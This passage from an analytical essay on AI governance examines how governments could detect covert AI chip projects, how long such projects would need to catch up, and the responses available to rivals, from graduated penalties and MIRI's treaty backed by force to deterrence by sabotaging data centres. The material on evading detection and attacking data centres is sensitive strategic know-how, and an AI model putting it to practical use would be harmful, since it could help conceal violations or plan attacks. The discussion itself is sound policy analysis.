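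A simple calculation shows how much depends on that. About half of the 200 million chips in the scenario work on AI research and development when superintelligence is roughly a year away. Suppose a hidden project needs to match the effective computing power of those 100 million chips, and that better algorithms multiply the value of each of its own chips by g every year. If it has n chips, it catches up after log(100 million / n) / log(g) years:

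| Yearly gain from algorithms | 500,000 hidden chips | 1.5 million | 3 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6-fold | 3.0 years | 2.3 years | 2.0 years |
| 3-fold | 4.8 years | 3.8 years | 3.2 years |
| 1.5-fold | 13.1 years | 10.4 years | 8.6 years |

At the sixfold annual rate that Ho and colleagues estimated, the decade shrinks to three years or less. A project with 500,000 chips would need at least ten years to catch up only if the gains reaching it stayed below a factor of 1.7 a year. This rate matters more than the number of hidden chips, since having six times as many chips would save the project only one year at the sixfold rate.

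The calculation is too pessimistic in some respects. As Davidson points out, many new methods mainly help large training runs, so they would do much less for a project with a quarter of 1 per cent of the world's chips. Chips also wear out, and a hidden project would struggle to replace them. In Plan A the monitored data centres keep improving too, so a project that only reached the level of 2029 would be years behind and would hardly have a decisive advantage. But the calculation shows that the plan has to slow algorithmic progress a great deal as well as count chips.

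Some critics doubt that a plan which leaves research open can find secret projects in time. One commenter on *AI 2040* expects researchers to find and publish an algorithm efficient enough to make an AI superhuman on modest hardware, and wants penalties for spreading such knowledge. The researcher Steven Byrnes has predicted that tens of thousands of groups could train such a system once the method was known. If they are right, counting large data centres would not be enough to find these projects.

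Another commenter replied that secrecy is also risky, because if only the American and Chinese governments knew of a very efficient method, each could use it without the other being able to tell. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, objects that limits on what researchers may say to each other would also make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks. The disagreement depends on whether a method exists that needs few chips. Most progress so far has needed more and more chips, which favours Plan A, but this is weak evidence about methods that nobody has found yet.

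### The chance of detection over several years

A covert project has to stay hidden every year that it runs. Suppose all sources of evidence combined have a 20 per cent chance of exposing it each year. The chance of exposing it within n years is then 1 − 0.8ⁿ, which is 67 per cent over five years and 89 per cent over ten. Modest detection can therefore be enough against a slow project, but the chance of exposing a project that needs only two years is 36 per cent.

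This assumes that the chance of detection each year is independent of earlier years, which may not be true. Suppose there is an even chance that existing methods can't detect the project at all, and that otherwise they have a 40 per cent chance of detecting it each year. The chance of detection in the first year is still 20 per cent, but it rises to only 46 per cent over five years and just under 50 per cent over ten, because repeating the same search doesn't help if the methods can't detect the project. The simple game between rival governments required a chance of one quarter to deter cheating, or two-thirds when a small lead was decisive. In this example, the chance would eventually exceed one quarter but never reach two-thirds, however long the project ran.

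Different kinds of evidence can also fail together. A government that controls its press and closely watches its engineers makes it harder to learn from both purchases and informants. Two reports may also come from the same original source, so the second adds nothing. To raise the chance of detection over many years, agencies need new methods and sources as well as more time.

False alarms make the evidence harder to act on. Suppose analysts examine 1,000 large buildings, one of which houses a secret project. Their method flags a real project 90 per cent of the time and wrongly flags 1 per cent of innocent buildings. They should expect about ten false alarms, and the chance that any one alarm is real is only about 8 per cent. If a second method is equally accurate and independent of the first, a building that both flag has an 89 per cent chance of being the real one. An alarm should therefore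 lead to a second check, preferably from inside the building.

Inspecting a suspected site can be slow and expensive. In 1998 American intelligence agencies suspected that a huge underground site at Kumchang-ri in North Korea would house a nuclear reactor. The United States negotiated for months and increased its food aid before North Korea let inspectors in. In May 1999 they found empty, unfinished tunnels. Data centres are far more common than suspicious underground sites, so an AI agreement would need a cheaper and faster way to settle doubts about them.

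### After detection, what?

In January 1961 Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US arms control agency, published "After Detection – What?" in *Foreign Affairs*. Negotiators were arguing about how to detect nuclear tests. Iklé argued that a government planning to break an agreement worries less about being discovered than about how the other side will respond. The other side may do very little, because the evidence may be ambiguous, a response costs money and risks war, and leaders who championed the agreement have a political reason to play down the violation.

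Germany's evasion of the Versailles Treaty fits Iklé's argument better than that of Dodge and Hochberg, who cite it as a warning about cheating. In March 1935 Germany announced that it had an air force and would introduce conscription, both of which the treaty banned, so nobody needed inspectors to discover the violations. Three months later Britain signed a naval agreement that let Germany build a fleet far beyond the treaty's limits.

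For a response to work, governments have to detect the violation, decide what to do and make the response take effect within the breakout time, which is the time between the start of a violation and the point at which the violator gains a decisive advantage. Suppose a covert project needs five years to gain that advantage, and its rivals need two years to agree on sanctions and make them effective. The rivals then have to discover the project within its first three years. If they have a 20 per cent chance of discovering it each year, their chance of doing so in time is 49 per cent, compared with 67 per cent if they could use all five years.

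The IAEA similarly tries to detect a diversion of nuclear material within about the time it estimates a state would need to turn that material into bomb components. The goal is one month for highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium, three months for plutonium still inside spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium, which needs much more work. If the IAEA detected a diversion on the last day of that period, there would be almost no time left for diplomacy.

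An AI agreement would need a similar range of detection deadlines. Someone who steals the weights of a dangerous model can run it almost at once, so detection comes too late to prevent much and the effort has to go into security. A declared site with 100,000 H100s can finish a training run of nearly 10²⁶ FLOP in four weeks, so inspectors would have to notice a forbidden run within days. A hidden project may need between two years and more than ten, depending on how fast algorithms improve. A single deadline would be either too long to help in the fast cases or so short that inspections would be needlessly intrusive in the slow ones.

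### Penalties that rise in steps

Daley's graduated penalties run from closer inspection to the loss of market access. A government could also stop chip sales and, as a last step, resume the training it had given up. Starting with small penalties makes sense when the evidence is uncertain, because a false alarm then does little harm. The government could resume training without anyone else's consent, but that would restart the race and so punish both sides.

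Graduated penalties are usually criticised as slow, and the delay can come from the political decision to impose them even when the legal process is fast. To avoid delay, the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran included a "snapback" clause that let any one of the main parties restore UN sanctions within about 30 days, with no veto for permanent members of the Security Council. Iran started enriching uranium to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade, in April 2021, but Britain, France and Germany did not use the clause until August 2025, more than four years later. The sanctions returned the next month.

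Automatic penalties would remove some of that hesitation, but they work poorly when false alarms are frequent. Governments could make the early steps automatic, such as an inspection within a few days of an alarm, and leave severe steps to a political decision. That works for a violation that takes years. With a four-week training run, it might leave enough time to switch off a declared site, but not for sanctions to persuade anyone to stop.

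Sanctions also work less well on a state that can supply itself. Existing controls already block much of what new chip sanctions would cut off, so the United States has less left to withhold from China. Restricting trade in other goods would hurt China more, but it would also hurt the United States.

### A treaty backed by force

The treaty that Scher and colleagues at MIRI proposed in November 2025 is meant to leave a violator with very few resources for quickly developing prohibited AI. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require supervision of those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility. People could keep using existing models.

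These limits are far below current practice. DeepSeek-V3, trained with about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would have broken the ban in 2024. Sixteen H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak speed would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so a single small cluster outside the system could do little. A hidden stock of 500,000 H100s could reach that total in less than an hour and a half and pass 10²⁶ in six days. The cap therefore does very little unless inspectors have found nearly all the chips.

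The treaty also restricts research that would make AI more capable or cheaper to train, because better algorithms would otherwise make the cap less effective. If a member or an outsider broke the rules, the others could begin with diplomacy and sanctions and go as far as destroying its AI infrastructure. MIRI's researchers think governments would accept this if they came to believe that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. Inspections would then take place under an open threat of force, as they did in Iraq after 1991.

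The research ban is the least developed part. MIRI's researchers admit that they have no precise definition of the research they want to restrict and no settled way to verify that it has stopped. They also cite early evidence that about two-thirds of recent advances in algorithms and engineering were developed with less computing power than 16 H100 chips provide. Limits on chips alone would therefore miss most of that work, although many ideas still need a large-scale test to confirm that they are useful.

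A halt also makes a hidden project more valuable. Plan A notes that a project with 100,000 chips gains little strategic advantage while monitored data centres keep advancing, but might gain a great deal if everyone else had stopped for ten years. MIRI would reply that moving ahead, even slowly, is more dangerous. The choice between the two plans depends on whether one fears a hidden project more than an authorised AI system.

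The threat of force is credible against a small country but much less so against a nuclear power. In 1964 American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites before its first bomb test, but President Johnson decided against it. China now has hundreds of warheads. A government that believed human survival was at stake might attack anyway, but unless its rival believed the same, the rival would see the attack simply as the start of a war. The treaty would also stop beneficial work, and anyone who thinks a catastrophe is unlikely will consider that too great a loss.

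### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that deterrence can work without a treaty. Under what they call mutual assured AI malfunction, a state that saw a rival making a bid for AI dominance would sabotage the project, starting with espionage and covert cyberattacks on training runs and going as far as physical attacks on data centres. The expectation of sabotage should deter both sides from trying. They argue that states are already in roughly this situation, and that governments should make it more stable by stating clearly what would provoke an attack and keeping data centres away from cities.

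This approach is fast, because a government can act as soon as it is sure enough, without an international vote. It is also feasible against many sites. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a 2025 report which found that relatively cheap attacks could disable leading American data centres for months.

The same finding also shows a weakness in deterrence by sabotage. The sites that are easiest to attack are large, known and commercial, and most of those are American. A covert project is safe from sabotage until someone finds it. The threat of sabotage therefore puts more pressure on the country that is more open about its data centres, and it gives both countries a reason to hide or protect theirs.

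Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang name their idea after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, but the comparison is loose. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and the victim can strike back even after losing its cities. An approaching AI breakthrough may look like any other training run. A government that waits for clear evidence may act too late, but if it acts early it may attack an ordinary commercial project. If alarms are as unreliable as in the example of the 1,000 buildings, most attacks based on a single alarm would hit the wrong target.

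The historical record of sabotage is mixed. Syria neither retaliated for the attack on Al Kibar nor rebuilt the reactor. Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges in 2009 and 2010, but Iran replaced them and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing. Iraq expanded its secret programme after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981. Sabotage can delay a project, but the target may then work harder and hide its work better. For AI, even a short delay might be valuable if safety researchers used it well, though falling training costs would also help the damaged project recover.

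Plan A includes a more orderly version of the same threat. Each country would place its newest computers where the other could reach and destroy them if the deal collapsed, so neither could gain by seizing its own chips and racing ahead. This could shorten the response to an open breach from years to days. The response also wouldn't depend on uncertain evidence, since a government that expels inspectors from a declared site makes its intentions fairly plain. But neither country could use this arrangement to threaten chips that the other had never declared.
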